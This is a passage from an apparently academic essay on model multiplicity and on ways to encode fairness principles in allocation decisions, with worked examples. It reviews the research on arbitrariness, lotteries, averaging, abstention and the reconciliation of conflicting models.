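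Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to algorithmic fairness. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, and varied nine choices, including which groups to drop from the training data, how to group incomes and what cut-off to apply, which gave 61,440 combinations. For each model, they measured the gaps between racial groups in true positive and false positive rates and took the larger as its unfairness score. The scores covered the full range from 0 to 1, and many models with similar performance had very different scores.

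They then calculated how much of the variation each choice explained. The division of the records into training and test data explained 37.5 percent, its interaction with the cut-off 31.3 percent, and the cut-off alone 8.1 percent. Few developers would expect the division of the records to matter most. Testing a random 1 percent of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, but not to rank the minor ones reliably.

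In a second test, Simson and colleagues evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing the model itself. For 94.5 percent of the models, the unfairness score changed by at least 0.9. They advise against some of these evaluation practices, such as leaving out small groups. A developer could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without altering it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

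A multiverse is not a Rashomon set, because it includes every combination however badly the resulting model performs. This makes it easier to adapt to encodings, which have no loss, but it leaves the work of excluding bad rules to the admission tests. The procedure for encodings would have four steps:

1. List the choices that the principle leaves open and the options for each.
2. State the admission tests before seeing who would be selected.
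3. Run every combination that passes on the same group of people.
4. Report the stable cases and the choices that change the most outcomes.

Suppose the agency decides that need and benefit must both count and lists three choices. It can add the scores or multiply them. It can give need the same weight as benefit or one and a half times as much (when multiplying, by raising need to the power 1.5). It can require a benefit score of at least 3 or set no minimum. The table shows who gets the three places under each of the eight combinations.

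| Scores combined by | Weight on need | No minimum benefit | Minimum benefit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | B, D, E | B, D, E |
| Sum | 1.5 | A, B, D | B, D, E |
| Product | 1 | B, D, E | B, D, E |
| Product | 1.5 | B, C, D | B, C, D |

B and D always get a place and F never does. The third place goes to E in five of the eight combinations, C in two and A in one. When one choice is changed and the other two are held fixed, changing the weight on need affects the selection in three of the four possible comparisons, switching between the sum and the product in two, and adding the minimum benefit in one. The agency should therefore spend most of its time on the weight. The choice between the sum and the product matters only when need has the greater weight, so the agency would miss its effect if it started from an equal weighting and varied one choice at a time.

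E's five combinations out of eight do not amount to a probability of 5/8, because the count would have been different if the agency had listed several more weights above 1. The list of options also determines whose outcome is stable. D is safe here but would lose to A and C under the need ranking, which this multiverse does not include.

### Who sets the admission tests

An institution that writes its own tests can choose them to suit the rule it prefers. The agency could use the strictest test in the earlier table to report that no applicant's outcome depends on the encoding, or use the loosest to report that every applicant's does and argue that its own rule is therefore no more arbitrary than any other. It could also add several near-copies of its preferred rule and report that most encodings agree with that rule.

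Stating the tests in advance prevents an agency from adjusting them once it knows who has applied. The safeguard is weaker if the agency has records of past applicants, because it can work out which groups each test would favour. NICE, for example, could check how each set of severity cut-offs would have affected past treatments before choosing one. Publishing every rejected encoding, with the reason for rejecting it and the effect of admitting it, would let outsiders see how much the results depend on each test.

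The public could also help to set the tests. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked 517 people from around the world how to build and evaluate a model of health insurance coverage. They recruited most of the participants through a music-themed citizen science website. The questions covered eight choices, which can be combined in 784,896 ways. They used the votes to weight these combinations, and proposed using the votes to discard unpopular options before training any models.

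The most popular way of evaluating the model improved on common practice by comparing all racial groups separately, whereas 53 of 59 studies in an earlier review had reduced them to two. The vote split almost evenly on whether to prioritize equal sensitivity or equal precision across groups, so Simson and colleagues kept both options. An agency could treat admission tests the same way, applying those with wide support and reporting results with and without the contested ones.

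However, popularity alone is not enough to decide which options to admit. About half of the participants chose to keep every racial group in the training data. The second most popular choice was to use only data from people who identify as White, so a rule that admitted the two most popular options would have admitted that one. Participants were also more likely to include a racial group if they belonged to it, so the result depends partly on who takes part.

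Consultation can become a form of gaming. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns against "participation-washing" and argues that consultation must be specific to its context. Visitors to a music website can say whether they think benefit should count, but they do not live with the consequences. An agency that asked only them could claim public support for its tests without hearing from any jobseekers.

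## What a person who loses out can object to

Suppose the support agency consults the public, publishes its admission tests and then ranks applicants by the sum of need and benefit. Applicant C misses out and learns that two other encodings, the need ranking and the need threshold, would have given C a place. C counts as affected under the ambiguity measure, but this does not show that anyone has wronged C. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether someone in C's position has a complaint, and they have mostly addressed the question for predictive models.

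### A reason for choosing this model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that institutions have to justify their choice of model as well as their use of one. Lenders could once answer a rejected applicant by saying they had used the most accurate model, because they assumed there was only one. That answer doesn't explain the refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

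Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who points out that no one is entitled to a particular model over an equally accurate one. A rejected loan applicant therefore cannot claim a right to a model that would have approved them. Kim's argument helps employers who switch to a less discriminatory model, because the people who lose out had no right to the old one. But Black and colleagues add that accuracy does not require any particular prediction for an applicant either. They think the lender owes the applicant a reason for the rejection, even if it does not have to approve the loan.

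On one account, a selection is arbitrary if nobody considered the alternatives, perhaps because nobody knew there were any, and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. A lender can justify its choice of model by writing down what it requires besides accuracy, such as similar error rates across groups, and why. Several models may still qualify, as Marx and colleagues found when they added a fairness criterion on the COMPAS data.

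The argument also applies to people whom all the models reject. Two models can make identical predictions but differ in what a rejected applicant would have to change to succeed next time, and the applicant can ask why the lender chose the model that makes this harder. Encodings can differ in the same way. The sum and the product currently select the same three people. C has a need score of 7 and a benefit score of 4. To be sure of a place against the same competitors, C would have to raise the benefit score to 7 under the sum but only to 6 under the product.

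American credit law supports only part of this demand. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, but they have to justify their decision process only when someone alleges that it disproportionately affects a protected group. Black and colleagues interpret the duty to explain as indirect pressure to have good reasons, since applicants are likely to question a reason with no obvious connection to repaying a loan.

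### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. They consider what a rejected person might mean by "arbitrary", mainly in hiring and lending. If the word means "unpredictable", the complaint depends on an expectation that the employer created, for example by listing qualifications in an advertisement. They are unsure whether even such a list binds an employer who realizes during interviews that the job requires something else.

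If "arbitrary" means that no rule constrained the decision, applicants can hardly call an algorithm's decision arbitrary. The rule may be too complex for them to understand, but Creel and Hellman think the case for explanations rests on other grounds. Explanations help expose prohibited factors, show applicants what they could improve, and let them correct errors, such as a record of a bankruptcy that never happened.

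The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is "unreasonable", but whether a decision is unreasonable depends on whose purposes it should serve. If a lender has a duty to serve society or the borrower, the wrong is breaking that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary adds nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore define an arbitrary decision as one that does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, such as making a profit. For example, an employer's decision to interview only people with purple shoelaces would normally be arbitrary. They argue that applicants have no general right to non-arbitrary decisions, although other rights can require them, as in criminal justice.

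On this definition, a model in the Rashomon set can still be arbitrary, because it may fail to serve the decision-maker's aims. The best model in a class belongs to the set even if it is useless, and an accurate cost model is little help to a hospital looking for the sickest patients. Jain and colleagues therefore go too far when they say, in their study of hospital places, that such a model cannot be arbitrary. They add that relying on a single model may still be unfair for other reasons.

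Creel and Hellman disagree with Black and colleagues partly about what "arbitrary" describes. Creel and Hellman apply it to a rule that does not serve its purpose, and Black and colleagues to an unconsidered choice between rules, each of which may serve its purpose well. They also disagree about whether people have a right to a non-arbitrary decision. Black and colleagues argue that American credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions by private lenders even when applicants can go elsewhere. Creel and Hellman can reply that the duty to explain decisions under these laws has the other uses they list, so it does not establish such a right.

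### One rule used everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when many institutions use the same rule. A manager with odd preferences does limited harm because other managers have different ones. But if many employers buy the same screening software, it can shut a person out of much of the job market. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used one supplier, HireVue. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, put the share at over 60 percent.

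Software can exclude people in this way even if it passes the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups, because it may still misjudge the same individuals every time. A non-arbitrary rule can also exclude people in this way, but then the institutions have at least some reason for using it, which can be weighed against the harm.

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose two agencies have three places each and the same six people apply to both. A, C and F get nothing from either agency if both use the sum, so the rate is 3/6. If one agency switches to the product, the rate stays the same because the product selects the same people. If it switches to the need ranking, only F misses out at both, and the rate falls to 1/6. Using different rules lowers the rate only if the rules select different people. In the hospital simulations,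 for instance, some qualified patients got no place under any of the sampled models.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts some arbitrariness in hiring, which may even be needed to keep employers from all making the same decisions, but treats arbitrariness as a serious concern where people lack equivalent opportunities elsewhere. Public services often have no equivalent. NICE's severity weights apply throughout the NHS in England, and inmates cannot choose a different prison service. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, a rule in such a service needs a justification even if only one institution uses it.

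Dividing England between two severity formulas would reduce systemic exclusion, but patients with the same disease would get different priority depending on where they lived. Black and colleagues note that governments also have a special legal burden to decide consistently. A public body therefore has less freedom to protect people by varying its rules, which makes its reasons for choosing one rule more important.

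### Equal claims and equal chances

Jain and colleagues also object to how institutions treat the people just below the line. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to that person for reasons of fairness, such as need or desert. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claims.

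Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If people with equal claims should get equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none. People with stronger claims should therefore have a better chance, but everyone with a claim should have some chance. On this view, a hospital that always enrols the patients with the highest scores is unfair to others with a claim, even if only one good model exists.

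Multiplicity strengthens the objection because it shows how uncertain an estimate of someone's claim can be. Jain and colleagues give an example from census data that researchers use to predict high or low income. In that data, 95 percent of people have exactly the same recorded features as someone in the other income group, so no model that uses only those features can tell the two apart.

Some critics reject the theory because nobody can reliably compare the strength of claims. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has this problem. The reply works for models, which estimate claims after someone has decided what the claims depend on. But choosing an encoding partly decides what they depend on. If scores measured the strength of claims, A's claim would be five times as strong as F's under the need ranking (10 to 2) but slightly weaker under the sum (11 to 12). The agency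 cannot give people chances in proportion to their claims until it has decided what those claims depend on.

Broome's theory also allows for objections in stable cases, where every encoding gives the same result. F never gets a place under the four encodings, so no measure of multiplicity detects a problem. But F has some need and would benefit greatly from a place, so on the claims view F can object to having no chance of one.

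### Mistakes of fact and missing reasons

A person whom a model rejects can often object that its prediction about them was wrong. An inmate may say that he would not have reoffended, or an applicant that she would have repaid the loan. The decision can make such a claim impossible to test, since an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. But a conflicting prediction from an equally accurate model is a good reason to doubt the first one.

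A cannot make this complaint about the sum, because the sum is not a prediction. The staff may have scored A's need incorrectly, but A could raise that objection under any encoding. A can still object that the sum is a wrong interpretation of the principle, or that whoever specified it had no reason, or no authority, to prefer it.

Black and colleagues' demand for a justification applies readily to encodings, although their paper does not cover translating a vague goal into a prediction target. But reasons for preferring one encoding are harder to find. A developer can choose between equally accurate models by asking which is easier to understand, but a specifier who prefers the sum to the need ranking will usually appeal to a view about how much need should count, which is what A disputes.

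A has less basis for objecting under Creel and Hellman's definition, because every defensible encoding serves the agency's aim as far as the principle states it. If the agency has not decided how to weigh need against benefit, it has no more specific aim for an encoding to frustrate. A would have to argue instead that the agency breached its public mandate. A private employer that sets its own principle has no such mandate, though applicants may have a complaint if it announced the principle and they relied on it.

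### Whether authorisation answers the complaint

People may still disagree about need and benefit after hearing all the arguments, but the agency has to fill its three places. If an elected council with legal power over the programme compares the encodings, hears objections and votes for the sum, it can tell A that no fact determined the answer, that somebody had to choose, and that voters gave it this task. That answers the complaint about authority. It also answers part of the complaint about reasons, since A can no longer say that nobody considered the alternatives.

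The reply works only if the council chose the encoding itself. If it adopted the principle and left a contractor's programmer to write the formula, the council did not vote on the programmer's decision to add the scores rather than multiply them. NICE's severity weights come closer to meeting this condition. NICE is a public body that consulted on the change and published the formulas and cut-offs, so patients can find out who decided and what they decided. But its aim of keeping costs level would have allowed many other cut-offs, so patients who lost out can still ask why it chose these.

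Some objections still apply after a council votes for the exact rule. If the rule misreads the council's principle, voting for it does not make it faithful to that principle, though the council can openly adopt a different one. A vote also does not give F the chance that Broome's theory requires. And if every agency in the country has to follow the authorised rule, the people it rejects cannot turn to an agency that uses a different rule.

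Authorisation does less to justify a choice of model than a choice of encoding, because a vote cannot make a forecast true. A prison service needs evidence that its model predicts reoffending, whoever approved it. But when the evidence leaves several models tied, choosing among them resembles choosing between encodings. A parliament could require prisons to resolve such ties in the inmate's favour, as Singh and Castillo propose, and both inmates and victims would know who was responsible for that policy. Officials who only approve "the most accurate model" have not made this choice and may not know that it exists.

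If new records show that one of the tied models predicts clearly better, the parliament's earlier decision also no longer justifies using the others as equals. Such records would not invalidate the council's vote for the sum.

### How lay people judge conflicting models

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, tested whether ordinary people share these concerns. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed 358 responses. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI:

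- offering patients a preventative care plan
- putting employees on probation
- detecting tumours
- choosing whom to audit for tax
- upgrading airline passengers
- rebooking passengers from an overfull flight
- giving customers early access to a shopping app
- removing fake reviews

After a preliminary survey of 199 people, the researchers chose these scenarios to differ in their stakes, in how clearly each decision has a right answer, and in whether the AI gives a reward or a punishment.

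Participants rated the AI's fairness on four seven-point scales. They then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but made different decisions in some cases, and rated the AI again. The average rating did not change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, ratings of whether the AI would make good and fair decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use it rose by 0.13. Both changes are tiny, and they run opposite to the suggestion by philosophers and computer scientists that multiplicity threatens the fairness of the procedure more than the fairness of the outcomes.

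Participants had much clearer views on what to do when the models disagree. Each participant chose between two options eight times, and some options carried a small extra cost. The table shows roughly how often they chose each option when it was available.

| When the two models disagree | Chosen |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | 60% |
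| Give the person the better outcome | 58% |
| Keep using the original model | 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | 33% |
| Choose at random | 28% |

The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high. Participants also preferred the original model to a random choice, although Meyer and colleagues note that the two are mathematically equivalent for someone who faces a single decision and does not know the model's output in advance. They suggest that people may value a fixed model for its predictability and accountability.

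The low score for random choice counts against the claims view as an account of what people find fair, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Before seeing the list of options, participants suggested their own, and only ten proposed random choice. Five of those ten were considering airline upgrades, where the number of seats is fixed. People may accept lotteries more readily when scarcity is obvious, though ten answers are too few to tell.

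Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that multiplicity is hard to grasp, that the scenarios were hypothetical and gave little detail, and that attitudes may differ outside the United States. They also did not tell participants that their own outcome depended on the choice of model, and they expect that telling them would lower the fairness ratings.

The survey's design may also have affected the results. Participants read an explanation of multiplicity, which described it as common, before they gave their first ratings, so the lack of change shows only that learning about a specific rival model made little further difference. Every scenario also used agreement with human experts as the measure of the AI's performance, and none mentioned that experts can disagree, which may have made an expert look like a source of correct answers. Singh and Castillo cite the survey as a reason not to randomize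 decisions about inmates, but none of the scenarios involved prison.

The preference for experts is also hard to apply to fairness rules. When two models disagree about a patient, a doctor who examines the patient may find something that neither model took into account. But if two severity formulas disagree, the doctor can only give an opinion about which is fairer, and so becomes the person specifying the rule.

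Meyer and colleagues asked only about models. In the studies of lay views on fairness rules, the kidney survey asked which patient should get an organ, and Simson, Draxler and colleagues asked which design options people preferred. Neither study asked participants whether a decision is less fair when another defensible reading of the same principle would have selected someone else.

Meyer and colleagues' design could test this with only small changes. Participants could rate the agency's use of the sum, learn that the need threshold fits the principle equally well but would give E's place to C, and then rate the sum again. If half of them read that an elected council had chosen the sum and the other half read that a programmer had, the survey would also test whether authorisation makes the result more acceptable.

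## Whether the remedies for multiplicity work for fairness rules

The survey participants who preferred a human expert to a random choice were deciding how to handle two conflicting models. Researchers have developed these options and several others in detail, and an agency with conflicting encodings of a fairness principle could try them. But they were developed for models that predict the same outcome, and some work only because that outcome eventually becomes known.

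### Averaging

An institution can avoid choosing between models by averaging their predictions. Let $f_1, \dots, f_K$ be the risks that $K$ models assign to one person, $\bar f$ their average, and $y$ the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). Then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The last term measures how far apart the predictions are. It cannot be negative, so the squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the models' average squared error. Suppose two models estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending at 40 and 80 percent, and he reoffends. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The averaged prediction is 60 percent, and its squared error is 0.16. This is less accurate than the second model's prediction, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be more accurate.

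In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, combined models were more accurate than individual ones and usually had small gaps in error rates between demographic groups. Part of the improvement came from leaving the most disputed cases undecided.

Averaging encodings can lead to a choice that none of them supports. In the earlier example of three health programmes, the severely ill children had weights of 1.7 under absolute shortfall and 1 under proportional shortfall, for an average of 1.35. Group 2, whose patients lose most of the little healthy life they have left, had weights of 1 and 1.2, for an average of 1.1. The table shows the weighted QALYs from each programme.

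| Programme | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Average of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 51 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| Milder condition | 46 | 46 | 46 |

If the health service can afford only one programme, it funds the children under absolute shortfall and Group 2 under proportional shortfall. The formulas differ on which patients are severely ill, but both put a severely ill group first. With the averaged weights, the service funds the milder condition instead.

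One defence of this result is that an official who thinks one of the formulas is correct, and gives each an even chance, would expect treating the milder condition to produce the most weighted health. But the official would be hedging between two views of severity, and would have to explain to both groups of severely ill patients why a policy of giving them priority had funded treatment for neither group.

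Averaging has a clearer purpose when encodings come from survey answers. The kidney study's pooled scores are a kind of average, and researchers can check how well those scores predict the choices of people outside the sample.

### Mixtures of reasonable rules

Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that any mixture of reasonable targets is arguably reasonable too. One point in favour of this view is that if every rule scores one applicant above another, so does every weighted average of their scores.

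A mixture can be easier to defend than its parts. Adding need and benefit produces the same order as averaging a ranking by need and a ranking by benefit. The sum reflects both halves of the principle "help those in need, but count what the help achieves", while each ranking reflects only one.

However, agreement about who gets a place can be lost. Suppose three patients compete for two places under two rules that a hospital considers reasonable.

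| Patient | Score under one rule | Score under the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Q gets a place under either rule but loses it under the average. If the scores are forecasts of the same outcome, the hospital can tell Q that the average is probably the better forecast. If the scores express different views of fairness, the hospital has to defend the average as a rule in its own right, perhaps by arguing that a very high score on one measure should make up for a low score on the other.

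Some rules forbid trading one goal for another, and averaging undermines them. Suppose one specifier insists on an income floor of $12,000 and another wants only the highest average income. In the students' exercise with four income distributions, the first would choose Y and the second W. To average the two rules, a programmer has to turn the floor into a penalty, such as $2 for each dollar by which the lowest income falls short. Before averaging, this penalty still leads to Y. Averaging it with the other specifier's penalty of zero reduces it to $1, which leads to X, where the poorest receive $2,000 less than the floor.

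The programmer could instead start with a penalty of $100. The average would then be $50, the rule would select Y, and the specifier who cares about average income would have no influence. The idea of a strict floor doesn't determine which penalty is right. The same difficulty arises with a strict order of priority, such as "need first, and benefit only to break ties", because the programmer has to decide how many points of benefit equal one point of need, even though the rule's supporters hold that no amount of benefit does.

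Watson-Daniels and colleagues' suggestion therefore works best for aims that an institution is willing to trade off. A hospital might accept somewhat less illness among the patients it enrols in return for larger savings. Even then, it should check for patients like Q before adopting a mixture.

### Drawing lots

Jain and colleagues, who base their case for lotteries on Broome's theory of claims, recommend a partial lottery, which leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. They do so because of the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection to Broome that it would be very unfair if someone who would otherwise lose a finger won a medicine that another person needed to survive.

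An institution with $k$ places sets aside $k'$ of them for the lottery and gives the rest to the people with the highest scores. It then draws the winners of the $k'$ places one at a time from a pool of people whose scores are close to the cut-off. In each draw, a person's chance is proportional to their score.

One test of the lottery used Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The models predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year without help, and support programmes had places for a quarter of the people. Half of the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, and the lottery distributed the other half among people between about the 62nd and 87th percentiles of predicted risk. Without a lottery, 63.3 percent of places went to people who did stay unemployed. The lottery lowered this share by only 0.8 percent.

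The loss is probably small because the predictions are not very informative. Among people who had received no help, 44 percent stayed unemployed for at least a year, so even the highest scores identified them only moderately well. Scores near the cut-off hardly differed.

A second version uses the disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 selected got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by the share of models that selected them. The table compares the utility of this lottery with that of allocating the same number of places by lot near the cut-off.

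| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | Utility with no lottery | Weighted by share of models | Drawn near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Lotteries can also spread places more widely than switching models does. In Jain and colleagues' later study of hospital places, with places for half the patients, two draws of a partial lottery gave a patient the same result 89 percent of the time, compared with 94 to 99 percent for two models drawn from the same sample.

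The loss from a lottery over encodings depends on which encoding the support agency uses to measure it, so the agency cannot call the loss small without first deciding what matters. Suppose it draws one of its four encodings at random and applies it to all six applicants. The selected applicants' combined need and benefit scores would be about 4 percent lower, on average, than if the agency always used the sum. Their total need would be 21 percent lower than if it always used the need ranking.

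Choosing an encoding at random also requires deciding how likely each one should be. The share of 11 models that select someone estimates how often the training procedure would select them, but no such procedure produces a committee's list of encodings, so equal weights would be arbitrary. Public support is a better basis for the weights. Freedman's kidney rule roughly does this by drawing preferences from a distribution fitted to survey answers. This approach gives minority views some influence without treating them as equally common.

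Drawing an encoding at random, unlike drawing people at random, guarantees that each selection follows from at least one defensible reading of the principle. If the agency instead gave B a place and drew two of A, C, D and E, it might select A and E together, which none of the four encodings would do. However, a lottery over encodings cannot preserve a guarantee that only some of them include. If only half include an income floor, a draw with equal odds protects the poorest only half the time.

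Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because a court must judge each defendant without comparing them with others. By the same reasoning, lotteries do not suit a benefit to which everyone below a certain income is legally entitled, however the agency encodes "income". They are better suited to allocating scarce places, although the survey participants rarely chose lotteries.

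### Leaving disputed cases to a person

A majority vote among models does not help someone about whom the models are almost evenly split, since one or two votes still determine the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain. They train 101 models on random samples of the data, and the ensemble classifies a person only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which means that no more than 14 models can disagree with the majority.

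On older American census data, a single random forest wrongly predicted income for about 17 percent of people. The ensemble's error rate was 8 percent among the people it decided, while the error rate among those it set aside was close to 40 percent. Abstention thus identified people whose income was hard to predict from the data. But it can leave many cases undecided. With random forests, almost half of the cases in the COMPAS records would fall below the threshold. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by averaging models in groups before comparing them, but on the census data this raised the error rate among decided cases to 14 percent.

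Someone still has to decide the cases that the ensemble sets aside. A caseworker can interview an applicant and learn something that none of the models used, which is the best reason to hand over the case. But Jain and colleagues point out that judges often disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions about similar ones. Without new information, the caseworker's decision may be arbitrary too.

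For the six applicants, the four encodings agree only about B and F. A threshold of 0.75 would send A, C, D and E to a caseworker, who would have two places to divide among them. If the caseworker already has accurate scores for need and benefit, they may have little left to find out. Like the doctor faced with two severity formulas, the caseworker would then become the specifier. Another caseworker might choose differently, and applicants would have no published rule to challenge.

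Better data can reduce abstention among models, but the agency's encodings would continue to conflict over the same kinds of people, so the agency would need a caseworker in every round.

Deferral can still be useful if caseworkers record their reasons. A caseworker might note, for example, that A's low benefit score reflects the lack of a wheelchair-accessible course, which is a reason to change the course rather than reject A. If several caseworkers independently give places to applicants like C for the same reason, the agency can write that reason into its next rule. Over time, the agency would build up something like case law, but caseworkers would have used their discretion on the earliest applicants without any such precedents.

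### Choosing the less discriminatory option

If several models are equally accurate, an institution can choose the one with the smallest disparities between groups. The 78 Catalan scoring models came from such a search. Singh and Castillo report that a tolerance of one percentage point was enough to reduce the largest gap in error rates to 5 percentage points or less among people released in 2019.

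The size of such a gap can vary greatly from one group of people to another. Before the search, the scoring models' gap in false positive rates averaged 30 points on the training data but only 2.5 points on the 2019 releases. This change happened to be favourable, but Jain and colleagues cite research in which models that looked less discriminatory during development became more discriminatory in use.

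Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others argued in 2024 that institutions in the United States have a legal duty to look for such models, and Jain and colleagues summarize their argument. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. A lender can defend a model with such an effect by arguing that it serves a business necessity, which usually means that it predicts well. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose.

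Multiplicity strengthens the claimant's position because it makes an equally accurate alternative more likely to exist. Rejected applicants can rarely find one themselves, since they have neither the data nor the model. In some cases, courts have required the defendant to show that it made a reasonable search. Black and colleagues conclude that institutions in fields such as credit, employment and housing may have a duty to search for such alternatives. The argument depends on the disparate-impact doctrine, so it matters in practice only where courts and regulators enforce that doctrine.

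Whether the argument extends to encodings depends on how one describes the agency's purpose. If the purpose is to help those in need while taking into account what the help achieves, all four encodings serve it, and a claimant could point to the least discriminatory of them. The agency might reply that its purpose is to help the people with the highest combined scores, which no other encoding serves as well. A court can compare models by how accurately each predicts the outcome, but for encodings it has to decide whether the agency has stated its purpose too narrowly.

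Choosing an encoding by its disparities also introduces another fairness principle, which must itself be encoded. Suppose A and C live in the countryside and the other applicants live in the city. The need threshold, which selects B, C and D, gives places to half of each group. Now suppose E and F are the only women. The sum, which selects B, D and E, gives places to half of the women and half of the men. The agency's preferred encoding would therefore depend on whether it compared rural and urban applicants or women and men.

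Selection rates may be the only suitable way to compare encodings, because error rates require a true outcome. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that even when several targets are observable, it is unclear how to weigh a high false positive rate for one against a low rate for another if nobody knows which is correct.

A tie-breaker of this kind can still be a good reason for a choice. A public agency usually has duties of equal treatment as well as a mandate, and it is reasonable to choose the reading of the mandate that best fits those duties. The agency can give this reason to applicants who ask why it preferred one encoding to another, provided it decided which groups to compare before it saw the results.

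### Correcting models against outcomes

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that two equally accurate models cannot disagree substantially once neither can be improved. Nobody can observe an individual's true risk, because each person either reoffends or does not. But researchers can observe how many people in a large group reoffend, and two models that disagree about enough individuals must also disagree about the average risk in some large group.

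Their procedure first finds the people for whom the models' predictions differ by more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$. It groups them by which model predicts the higher risk and compares each group's predictions with the actual outcomes. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 released inmates, the first model predicts an average risk of 60 percent, the second predicts 40 percent, and 45 percent reoffended. The first model is 15 points too high, so the procedure subtracts 15 points from each of that model's predictions for the group. This lowers the model's average squared error in the group by $0.15^2$, or 0.0225. The procedure then looks for the next group on which the models disagree.

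Let $\alpha$ be the share of people about whom some disagreement is acceptable, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the models' initial average squared errors. Each correction lowers the error of the corrected model by at least $\alpha\epsilon^2/16$. Since errors cannot fall below zero, the procedure must stop after at most

$$T \le \frac{16\,(B_1 + B_2)}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2}$$

corrections. By then, the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ for less than a share $\alpha$ of people.

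Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the reconciliation procedure on pairs of similarly accurate models, using five standard datasets, including the COMPAS records. It finished quickly and left the models with almost identical predictions. The researchers also applied it repeatedly to larger sets of models, and showed an advantage over simple averaging. If only one model is accurate about a sufficiently large minority group, averaging can dilute what that model has learned. Reconciliation preserves it, because comparing predictions with outcomes reveals the other models' errors about that group.

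The corrected models may fall outside the original class. Roth and colleagues explain that predictive multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to a class such as linear models or small decision trees. A corrected score can depend on how two models compared at each step of the correction, so a prison service that wants a short scoring sheet may have to accept multiplicity or give up the sheet.

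Agreement also does not mean that the predictions are true. The corrections reduce error, but they stop when the two models agree, which may be long before either gives people's actual risks. Agreement on probabilities may not improve decisions such as whom to treat. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which agreement makes decisions worse, and proposes reconciling the decisions as well.

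Even when the procedure succeeds, the models still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who has little reason to care that the models agree about 99 percent of other people. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction most favourable to Kasey. Both are practical, they say, only because few people are in Kasey's position.

### Putting disputed cases to the people whose principle it is

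No record of outcomes can show that the sum is wrong about A. The agency can still use disagreements to see where it needs evidence. It can ask the people whose principle it is, such as the councillors who adopted it or the public they represent, how they would decide the disputed cases, instead of checking what happened to those applicants.

The last place goes to E under the sum and to C under the need threshold, so the agency could start by asking people which of the two should come first, describing them only by their need and benefit. Suppose most people put C before E, and also before A, who has the greatest need but would gain very little.

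Putting C before E counts against both the sum and the product, which give E a higher score. Putting C before A counts against the need ranking. Only the need threshold fits both answers. A different weight on need cannot rescue the sum. With a weight of $w$, C beats E only if

$$7w + 4 > 4w + 9, \quad \text{so } w > 5/3,$$

and C beats A only if

$$7w + 4 > 10w + 1, \quad \text{so } w < 1.$$

No weight meets both conditions, but the agency can adjust the product. If it raises need to the power 1.5 before multiplying, C scores 74, E scores 72 and A scores 32.

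The two remaining rules, the need threshold and the adjusted product, both select B, C and D, so two questions were enough to determine who gets a place in this round. The two rules could still give different results for other applicants.

In reconciliation, people comparing models only have to agree on the data, but this procedure also requires agreement on whose judgement counts, and the councillors may answer differently from jobseekers. If 55 percent put C before E, the agency has learned what a majority thinks, but more data would not show that the other 45 percent are wrong.

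Asking further questions also may not lead to a single rule. Reconciliation has to end because every correction to a model reduces a measured error. But majority votes can put C before E, E before A, and A before C, even if each voter has a consistent ranking. No ranking of the three applicants fits all these answers. The agency would then need another way to combine people's views, and that choice could decide the result.

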